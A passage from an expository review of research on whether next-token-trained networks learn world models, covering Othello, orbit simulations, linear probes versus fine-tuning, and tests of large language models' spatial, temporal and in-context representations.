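| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.49 → 0.59 | 0.94 → 0.73 |

The trained networks scored well on lines of two or three positions, but their scores fell as the line grew longer. The transformer did worse than the other four networks, which all carry a memory from step to step. This fits the proof that an optimal recurrent network must keep what it needs for later predictions in its memory, while a transformer can look back at the moves.

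The Othello scores are harder to interpret. The RNN with random weights has a D-IB of 0.99 and an R-IB of only 0.24, much like the learner that guesses. The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. When the researchers raised the number of examples from 10 to 500, the trained transformer's R-IB fell from 0.86 to 0.58 and its D-IB rose from 0.36 to 0.85. The test covered only the first ten moves, and the openings were all reorderings of the same moves so that a network could not succeed just by recognising which moves had occurred.

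The results were more favourable in another experiment from the same study, in which the researchers fine-tuned the networks on larger data sets to answer three questions about the board, such as whether it held more black or white discs. On that question, next-token training raised the transformer's accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6% and the LSTM's from 78.6% to 90.1%. All five networks improved on all three questions. They had evidently learned something about the colours of the discs that they could use for a new task.

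Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better scores on the probe also did better on these questions, but they omit the sign of the correlations. They summarise each network's scores as R-IB divided by (1 − D-IB). Across the five trained networks, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.7 between this ratio and accuracy on each question. The RNN has the highest ratio and the lowest accuracy. Five networks are too few to establish a trend, but these results do not support using the probe to predict which network will adapt best.

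### Grouping boards by their legal moves

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks extrapolate by something simpler than the full state, treating two boards alike when both allow the same next moves. They calculated D-IB separately for pairs of different states with the same legal moves and pairs with different legal moves. On Othello, the transformer scored 0.46 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different ones. On the line of five positions, where the three middle positions allow the same moves, its scores were 0.63 and 0.71. All the other networks also separated states less well when the legal moves were the same.

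The researchers then fine-tuned networks to output the whole Othello board. The predicted boards often contained errors, but many of the wrong boards allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board.

In a game where moves are chosen at random, two boards with the same legal moves require the same next-move prediction, so next-token training does not directly reward the network for telling them apart. The same is true of belief states in Zero-One-Random that differ only in their predictions for later tokens.

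Training on next-move prediction can indirectly lead a network to compute features it doesn't need for the next move. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) traces this by splitting each training update into three parts. The *direct* part comes from the next prediction. The *pre-cached* part comes from later predictions, because attention heads at later moves can read the vector computed now. The *shared* part arises because a transformer uses the same weights at every move. If working out the colour of a disc on D5 is useful at move 30, the network will also tend to do it at move 20, even if that disc doesn't affect which moves are legal then.

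Rofin and colleagues trained a transformer on random Othello games and estimated how much each part contributed to representing the squares. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, in arbitrary units:

| Part of the training update | Squares that affect the next legal moves | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.9 to 12.4 | −4.7 to 2.7 |
| Pre-cached | −2.0 to 0.7 | 0.6 to 3.1 |
| Shared | 4.8 to 12.5 | 2.9 to 9.9 |

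For squares that don't affect the next moves, the direct part could be zero, but the other two parts are positive. Accordingly, probes recovered these squares less accurately than the others but still better than chance, and the gap grew in deeper layers.

The network therefore still represents the rest of the board, which is consistent with the nearly perfect accuracy of linear probes on Othello-GPT. The preference for legal moves that Vafa and colleagues found must largely reflect which parts of the representation fine-tuning uses.

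### Learning orbits or forces

The result of the orbit experiment might mean that prediction is the wrong training task for finding laws, but it might also depend on the network's inputs and how much of the past it receives. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined these two factors in *From Kepler to Newton*.

They first examined the coordinate tokens. Each of the 7,000 bins starts with a random vector, so neighbouring bins are initially no more alike than distant ones, and the network has to learn their order from data. In the transformer that Vafa and colleagues had released, the best linear readout of a bin's coordinate from its vector had an *R²* of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit became four blurred clouds of points.

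In small experiments with a point swinging back and forth along a line, the error in this map followed

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}$$

where *D* is the number of training tokens and *V* the number of bins. With twice as many bins, a network needs about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Fewer bins make the map easier to learn but the positions less precise.

The alternative is to feed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers, which removes the need to learn a map. Vafa and colleagues had tried this, but it worked less well. Liu and colleagues found that when the network continued an orbit from its own predictions, small errors built up until the planet fell into the star or flew away. Adding random noise to the input positions during training largely solved this. With the best amount of noise, networks with numerical inputs predicted more accurately than networks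 with bins at every training set size.

Even then, the networks did not represent forces precisely. That depended on how many past positions they could see:

| Past positions available | *R²* for forces | *R²* for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

These are the best results of linear probes over all layers. A network with a long view seems to work out the planet's ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler did. With only two positions it represents the force, as Newton's method requires. The reason is visible in the standard formula for simulating an orbit in small time steps:

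$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - (\Delta t)^2\, \frac{GM}{|\vec r_t|^3}\,\vec r_t$$

Here *r⃗* is the planet's position relative to the star, *M* the star's mass, *G* the gravitational constant and Δ*t* the time step. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the third is the pull of gravity. Two positions are enough for the calculation only if the star's mass is known.

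Liu and colleagues set *GM* to 1 in every simulation, so their network never had to infer it. In the original experiment, the star's mass varied from 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's. A network given only two positions could not have distinguished a slow planet near a light star from the same planet near a heavy one. It would have needed at least a third position to measure the star's pull. The limit of two positions therefore suits Liu and colleagues' data set and would have to change for others.

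The results weaken the case against prediction itself, since one network learned orbit geometry and another learned forces from the same training task. But the networks with a long context predicted more accurately, so a developer who chose the network with the lowest error would have chosen one that fits ellipses. Liu and colleagues relied on linear probes, so it is unknown whether their force-based network would do well on the fine-tuning tasks that the original transformer failed.

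### Whether fine-tuning is a fair test

Fine-tuning changes the network that it is supposed to measure. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment and compared fine-tuning with probes that left the network unchanged. They measured how well each method's force predictions correlated with the true forces in 50 sets of systems outside the training range:

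| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 |
| Small neural probe on the unchanged network | 0.88 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

Before fine-tuning, the network already contained much of the information needed to predict the force, but full fine-tuning degraded it. The neurons that changed most ended up carrying less information about the planet's speed and its distance from the star. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. The formula they recovered from the linear probe also contains 1/*r*², which is missing from the formulas recovered from the fine-tuned network.

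This defence of the world model is incomplete. The recovered formula has an extra term made of sines, and on the real solar system the probe's correlation for Venus was only about 0.4. The probe was compared with a linear function of the raw positions, which is a weak baseline because it cannot compute 1/*r*². An untrained network might have done better. Internò and colleagues also fine-tuned with a learning rate of 0.001, five times the rate that Vafa and colleagues had found best for their force vectors, so their fine-tuning may have damaged the model more. A single star mass cannot explain the five false formulas, because the fine-tuning data for that test contained stars of many masses.

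Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues trained networks to simulate an exploding star, and none learned to predict it well. A linear probe for the star's internal energy was off by 140% on average. After full fine-tuning, the error was 18%, apparently because the network learned the energy task from the new labels.

A probe can show that the state is available, but it takes fine-tuning to show whether a particular training method uses it. Even without fine-tuning, a network may make little use of the state that a probe recovers. Balogh and Jelasity found that, in their chess networks, the board probe and the next-move prediction relied on almost independent directions in the activations. When an opponent forced a network into an illegal move, the board recovered by the probe often showed that the move was illegal.

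The poor force predictions are a real failure for someone who plans to fine-tune a network on a few measurements, whatever the network contained beforehand. They are much weaker evidence about what prediction teaches a network, because fine-tuning changes the network before it is tested. The taxi network's failures after detours do not have this problem, because the researchers tested that network on its original task without changing it.

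### Kepler's geometry as a world model

Liu and colleagues treat fitting ellipses as something less than a model of the governing mechanism. By the definitions used for other toy worlds, however, it can be a complete world model. Around a star of known mass, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse, its place on the ellipse and its direction of travel, and these determine the position and velocity in turn. Kepler also supplied a rule for updating the state:

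$$E - e \sin E = \frac{2\pi t}{T}$$

Here *e* measures how elongated the ellipse is, *T* is the time for one orbit, *t* is the time since the planet was closest to the star, and *E* is an angle that gives the planet's position on the ellipse. Increasing *t* by one step and solving for *E* gives the next position. Vafa and colleagues generated their training orbits by solving this equation. A network that did the same would have recovered the generating process exactly, without representing any forces.

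It would also have enough information to work out the planet's acceleration. With distances in units of the Earth's distance from the Sun, times in years and masses in units of the Sun's mass, *T*² = *a*³/*M*, where *T* is the orbit's period, *a* is half the length of the ellipse and *M* is the star's mass. A planet with *a* = 4 takes eight years to orbit a star as heavy as the Sun but four years to orbit one four times as heavy. The star's mass can therefore be calculated from the size and period of the orbit, and the planet's acceleration is proportional to *M*/*r*², where *r* is its distance from the star. A linear probe might miss the acceleration because calculating it involves powers and division.

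Some systems that predict the sky accurately are further from the truth. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* gives the example of Ptolemy's Earth-centred system, which predicted the positions of the planets and the Moon well but implied that the Moon was sometimes twice as close as at other times. Observers on Earth mostly recorded directions, which gave little information about distances.

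Kepler's model gives the right distances unless the planet stops following a fixed ellipse. Newton's model can include the pull of a second planet passing close by as one more force, but Kepler's cannot. Vafa and colleagues left the planets' pull on each other out of their simulations, so no training sequence favored Newton's model over Kepler's. Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based network would cope better with such unfamiliar cases.

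## What toy worlds can show about large language models

Othello-GPT, the taxi networks and the orbit transformer were each trained on one small world. How much we can learn from them about language models depends on the claim. Othello-GPT refutes the claim that training on prediction can never produce a world model, because when researchers edited its internal board, its predicted moves changed to fit. The taxi network trained on shortest paths refutes the claim that accurate prediction always produces a world model, since nearly all its turns were legal but a single detour usually ruined its route.

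One counterexample from a toy world, however small, is enough to refute a general claim. But a result from a toy world doesn't show whether a particular language model keeps track of, say, who knows what in a novel. To find out, we need evidence from the language model itself, or a reason to think it resembles the toy model in the respects that produced the result.

Even a mechanism that researchers have studied closely in a toy domain may not carry over to other settings. The models that Li, Guo and Andreas fine-tuned on shuffled objects combined the shuffles layer by layer, but Tang and colleagues found no such layer-by-layer process in pretrained models given text about objects in boxes.

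### Haugeland's objection

John Haugeland raised a more basic doubt about small worlds in a 1985 book. He wrote that a blocks world approximates a playroom "more as a paper plane approximates a duck", and that SHRDLU did well only because its tabletop contained nothing that could require real understanding. *John Haugeland on the failure of micro-worlds* (2026), a post on the blog The Universe of Discourse, revisits his objection.

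Haugeland imagined offering SHRDLU a squirt gun for a big red block. The word "trade" isn't in SHRDLU's vocabulary. When the user defines it as a free exchange of property, "free" is missing too, and each further definition contains another missing word. A child would haggle, knowing among other things that a second squirt gun is worth less than the first. Haugeland concluded that any fact might matter in a trade, so nobody can divide the world into independent fragments and model them one at a time.

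In February 2026, the blog's author asked the language model Claude to imagine a blocks world and made it the same offer. Claude replied that it had no way to accept a squirt gun but could add a red block anyway. When the author suggested simply declaring the gun to be Claude's, Claude agreed and joked about using it to threaten pyramids that wouldn't stack. The author concludes that a language model like Claude necessarily includes a model of the world in general.

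The conversation shows that language models have overcome the obstacle that stopped SHRDLU. It is weaker evidence that they contain a world model, because the dispute is about whether such answers require one. Claude may also have read about Haugeland's example in training. Haugeland's argument also limits what researchers can test. If any fact might matter, nobody can write down the complete world state for a probe to recover, so studies of language models can test only fragments of it.

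Benjamin Spiegel makes a related objection in The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025). The moves of an Othello game determine the board, but a description in words may not determine the physical situation behind it. That limits what a model can learn about the situation from text, but an optimal predictor would still assign probabilities to the situations that fit the text, as far as they affect later words.

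Spiegel also suspects that language models learn elaborate rules about symbols instead of facts about the world. A model might reject "the fridge is in the apple" because of a special rule for those two nouns, without representing that fridges are larger. Testing a model on pairs of objects that never appear together in its training text should distinguish the two possibilities, because a representation of size would still help with those pairs and a rule for two specific nouns would not.

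### How learning from text differs

Language models train on far more varied sequences than the taxi networks did. This difference favours the view that they learn world models, because in regression experiments by Raventós and colleagues, a transformer trained on enough varied tasks switched from relying on those tasks to using a general method. But text also describes far more kinds of situation than a street map contains, and many combinations of them never appear in the training data.

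Text also often includes explicit rules. Othello-GPT had to infer from moves alone which discs change colour, while a language model can learn from the written rules of Othello and from programs that play it. This makes the rules easier to learn, but a model could reproduce them correctly and still fail to track the discs' colours during a game.

The way the loss weights errors probably works against learning a world model. Much of the uncertainty in text is about wording, such as whether a writer chooses "big" or "large". A fact about the described situation may help predict only a few tokens, and rare cases add little to the average loss. A network with little capacity would lower its loss more by learning common phrases first, though a larger one may have room for a world model too.

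A language model also uses the same weights for many tasks. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, studied the effect of this sharing with 5,075 real cities, identified in the training data only by code numbers. Transformers learned up to seven tasks, such as giving the distance between two cities or deciding whether two lines between cities cross. Networks that learned a single task arranged the cities very differently from each other. Networks that learned two or three tasks arranged them much more similarly, even when the networks had no task in common. Networks could not learn the line-crossing task alone, but they learned it when it was paired with any other task.

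Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic to a network that had learned all seven tasks. Fine-tuning on angles involving the new cities helped the network use them in every task, but fine-tuning on distances helped only with distances. Fine-tuning on some tasks even hindered the network from placing the new cities on its existing map. Training one network on several tasks favours a common map, but the network doesn't always use what it learns from one task in the others where it would help.

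After next-token training, developers usually train language models further by reinforcement, which rewards successful answers and actions. Zhu (2026) argues in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that ordinary text already gives models practice in predicting the results of actions, because it describes so many actions and their results, and that training through interaction can strengthen this ability. Training directly on results also helps. *From Word to World* (2025) reports that open models trained on records of actions and their outcomes predicted the next state with 99% and 98% accuracy in two text worlds.

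High reward is weaker evidence of a world model than accurate prediction is, since control experiments by Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed that a system can get high reward with a poor model of the dynamics. Current language models are also trained with reinforcement learning, so any world model they have may not come from prediction alone.

### Facts that follow from other facts

A model with a coherent picture of its world should be able to infer facts that are missing from its training data. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (Detkov and Thomson, 2026) tested this in artificial worlds with 1,024 states. Where each action led from each state was arbitrary, except that the actions obeyed a rule. In one world, the action R always undid the action L, so if L led from state 7 to state 3, R had to lead from 3 to 7. The networks trained on 95% of the transitions, and the other 5%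 could all be deduced from those and the rule.

Detkov and Thomson trained networks on the same paths in two ways. With *next-state training*, the network received every state along the path. With *compositional training*, it received only the starting state and the actions, so it had to compute where two actions in a row would lead.

After next-state training, transformers fitted the training data perfectly but did no better than chance on the missing transitions. Larger networks and longer training did not help, and recurrent networks also failed. Compositional training raised average accuracy to 96% for three kinds of rule: that one action undoes another, that the order of two actions doesn't matter, and that one action equals two others in succession. Neither method worked for a rule that repeating an action three, four or five times returns the system to its starting state.

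A likely reason is that a network that sees every state can treat each transition as a separate entry in a table. Hiding the states rewards it for relating the entries to one another. Even with the states hidden, accuracy fell when a missing fact depended on other missing facts. It was 95% for facts that followed directly from the training data, 49% for those that needed one more round of inference and 15% for those that needed two more. Training on paths of four actions instead of two raised accuracy on the middle group from 49% to 95%.

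The same researchers fine-tuned pretrained language models, with 270 million to 4 billion parameters, on facts about 512 renamed people. One version of the text named everyone in a chain, as in "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera". The other left out the middle person, as in "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". The models then had to complete facts the text had not stated directly. They were right about 1% of the time with the first wording. With the second, they inferred predecessors from successors, or the reverse, 45% of the time, and grandparents 73% of the time. The models did not learn to infer children from parents from either wording, possibly because a parent can have several children.

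Part of the 73% comes from sentences that nearly give the answer, since a parent's parent is a grandparent. When Detkov and Thomson removed such paths from an artificial world, accuracy in that world fell from 92% to 50%.

Both groups of language models were trained to predict the next token, so that objective alone can't explain the failure. Much of the difference came from the wording of the data, and ordinary text contains both kinds of sentence. The models were also small and had to answer from memory. A model given the facts in its prompt could do better.

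### Maps and timelines in Llama-2

The best-known evidence from a large model comes from *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, in which Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fitted linear probes to predict locations and dates from Llama-2's activations on the names of places, people and artworks. In the 70-billion-parameter version, *R²* was 0.91 for places around the world and 0.84 for the death years of historical figures, but only 0.36 for places within New York City.

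The model might store only each place's country, and the probe might learn where the countries are. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out when fitting the probe. On average, the predictions for 16% of other places then fell closer to a place's true location than the prediction for that place did, compared with 7% when the probe was fitted on other places in the same country and 50% for guessing. The probe tended to put the missing countries in the right direction but at the wrong location. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model itself represents space.

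Barenholtz found that most of the probe's accuracy comes from information about countries. Placing every city or landmark at the average location for its country gives an *R²* of about 0.96, higher than the 0.88 from the probe on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. When Barenholtz removed the information about countries from the activations, the probe's *R²* fell almost to zero. But the remaining activations still helped to order places within a country, with a correlation of about 0.5, so the model also encoded some geography within countries.

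A language model's map of places may come from word statistics. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) shows that how often two place names occur together depends mainly on the distance between them. This pattern is enough to produce a curved map in simple word vectors, and the paper reports similar shapes in language models. A model can therefore learn a rough map by learning which words go together, and finding the map doesn't show whether the model can reason with it.

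Gurnee and Tegmark had some evidence that the model uses its timeline. They held one neuron in the smallest Llama-2 at different values while the model completed sentences about when a song, a film and a book were written. Changing the neuron's value changed the predicted decade in all three cases. However, they only conjectured that such representations belong to a fuller model of causes and effects.

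### Whether models treat equivalent situations alike

Another test needs no access to the activations. Vafa and colleagues gave language models logic puzzles in which three people sit in three seats. The world state is the set of arrangements that fit the statements so far. "A is in seat 1" and "B is in seat 2" leave only one arrangement, and so do "B is in seat 2" and "C is in seat 3". A model that tracks the possible arrangements should therefore accept the same further statements after either pair. The researchers scored this with the compression measure, and also tested distinction, as they did for the taxi networks. Some of the 2024 results were:

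| Model | Complete puzzles solved | Compression | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 83% | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3 (70B) | 98% | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 98% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 0.21 | 0.56 |

GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements fixed the whole arrangement, but its compression score was lower than GPT-3.5's. Both models are now old, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the test on current ones.

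Newer studies measure consistency in other ways. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether seven frontier models obey the law of total probability:

$$P(A) = P(A \mid B)\,P(B) + P(A \mid \text{not } B)\,P(\text{not } B)$$

Suppose a model puts the chance of rain at 30%, and the chance that a match is cancelled at 80% if it rains and 10% if it doesn't. To be consistent, it should put the overall chance of cancellation at 31%. After the researchers allowed for the effects of rewording, two of the seven models were consistent to within about two percentage points on average. Within every model, large inconsistencies tended to go with inaccurate answers. Models that reasoned at greater length were not more consistent.

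*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) tests whether models contradict themselves across repeated samples of their answers. Frontier models scored highly for consistency, while models fine-tuned on narrow data contradicted themselves often. Some of the inconsistency that earlier studies found in frontier models may come from ambiguous questions or from models having no preference between two options. The paper does not claim to prove that frontier models are coherent.

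The best current models therefore look fairly consistent on these tests, but the tests don't replace the seating puzzles. A model can give consistent probabilities for a few related questions and still misjudge whether two descriptions leave the same possibilities open.

### Small worlds inside a prompt

Researchers can also put a toy world whose true state they know into a language model's prompt and examine the model's activations. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models long strings of letters generated by 40 hidden Markov processes. They designed 30 of the processes for the study, so those were probably not in the models' training data. A model had to infer both the rules of the process and its current state from the letters alone.

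The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes recovered an ideal observer's belief states from the models' activations. The best *R²* for each model and process was between 0.83 and 0.99. The probes failed when the researchers shuffled the beliefs. For most of the processes, the beliefs contain more information than the next letter's probabilities, and the activations also contained this extra information.

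Balcells and colleagues then edited the part of the activations that the probes had identified. Targeted edits left predictions about as accurate as before, while inserting an unrelated belief made them much worse. This is the closest link so far between the theory of belief states and large language models. But the study tested models with at most 9 billion parameters, on processes that the researchers had selected because the models predicted them well.

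A model may still be unable to use such a representation for another task. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned unrelated words to the points of a line or grid and showed four open models long walks between neighbouring words. The models' vectors for the words came to reflect the layout. The models could continue a walk directly, but they often failed when a user's message contained the same walk and they had to reply with the next word.

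The researchers also asked the models to learn a rule from examples, such as matching each word with the one two squares below it. The open models reached about 40% accuracy on the smaller grid and did worse on the larger one. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates instead, some exceeded 75% on the smaller grid. The models could therefore often learn the rule when given the layout, but made little use of a layout they had inferred.

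GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did better on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The Gemini models were nearly perfect when the prompt included the coordinates. These were frontier models in 2025, and their successors may do better. The open models' results resemble the orbit experiment, where the network's activations contained information about forces, but fine-tuning failed to use it.

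### Why good answers do not identify the mechanism

Language models now reason, use tools and solve problems interactively in many fields, as Zhu notes. These abilities are very unlikely to come from a table of stored answers alone, but many other mechanisms could produce them. A model could update a world state as it reads, gather the relevant facts when a question comes, or work through the steps in writing. These three mechanisms can give the same answer to a familiar question but fail on different unfamiliar ones.

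*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) reports that GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-old children on a psychological test of whether someone understands another person's false belief. Its performance dropped when a researcher made small changes to the test's stories that kept the required inference the same. The test was designed for children, and interpreting its results relies on assumptions about how children think that may not hold for a language model.

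Millière and Buckner add that mistakes are equally ambiguous, since a system can have an ability and fail to show it. Balcells and colleagues found an example of this. The final predictions of one of their models, Qwen3.5-9B, were typically about as accurate as those of a predictor that looks only at the last three to five letters. But for most combinations of model and process, a simple readout trained on the model's activations predicted the next letter better than the model did.
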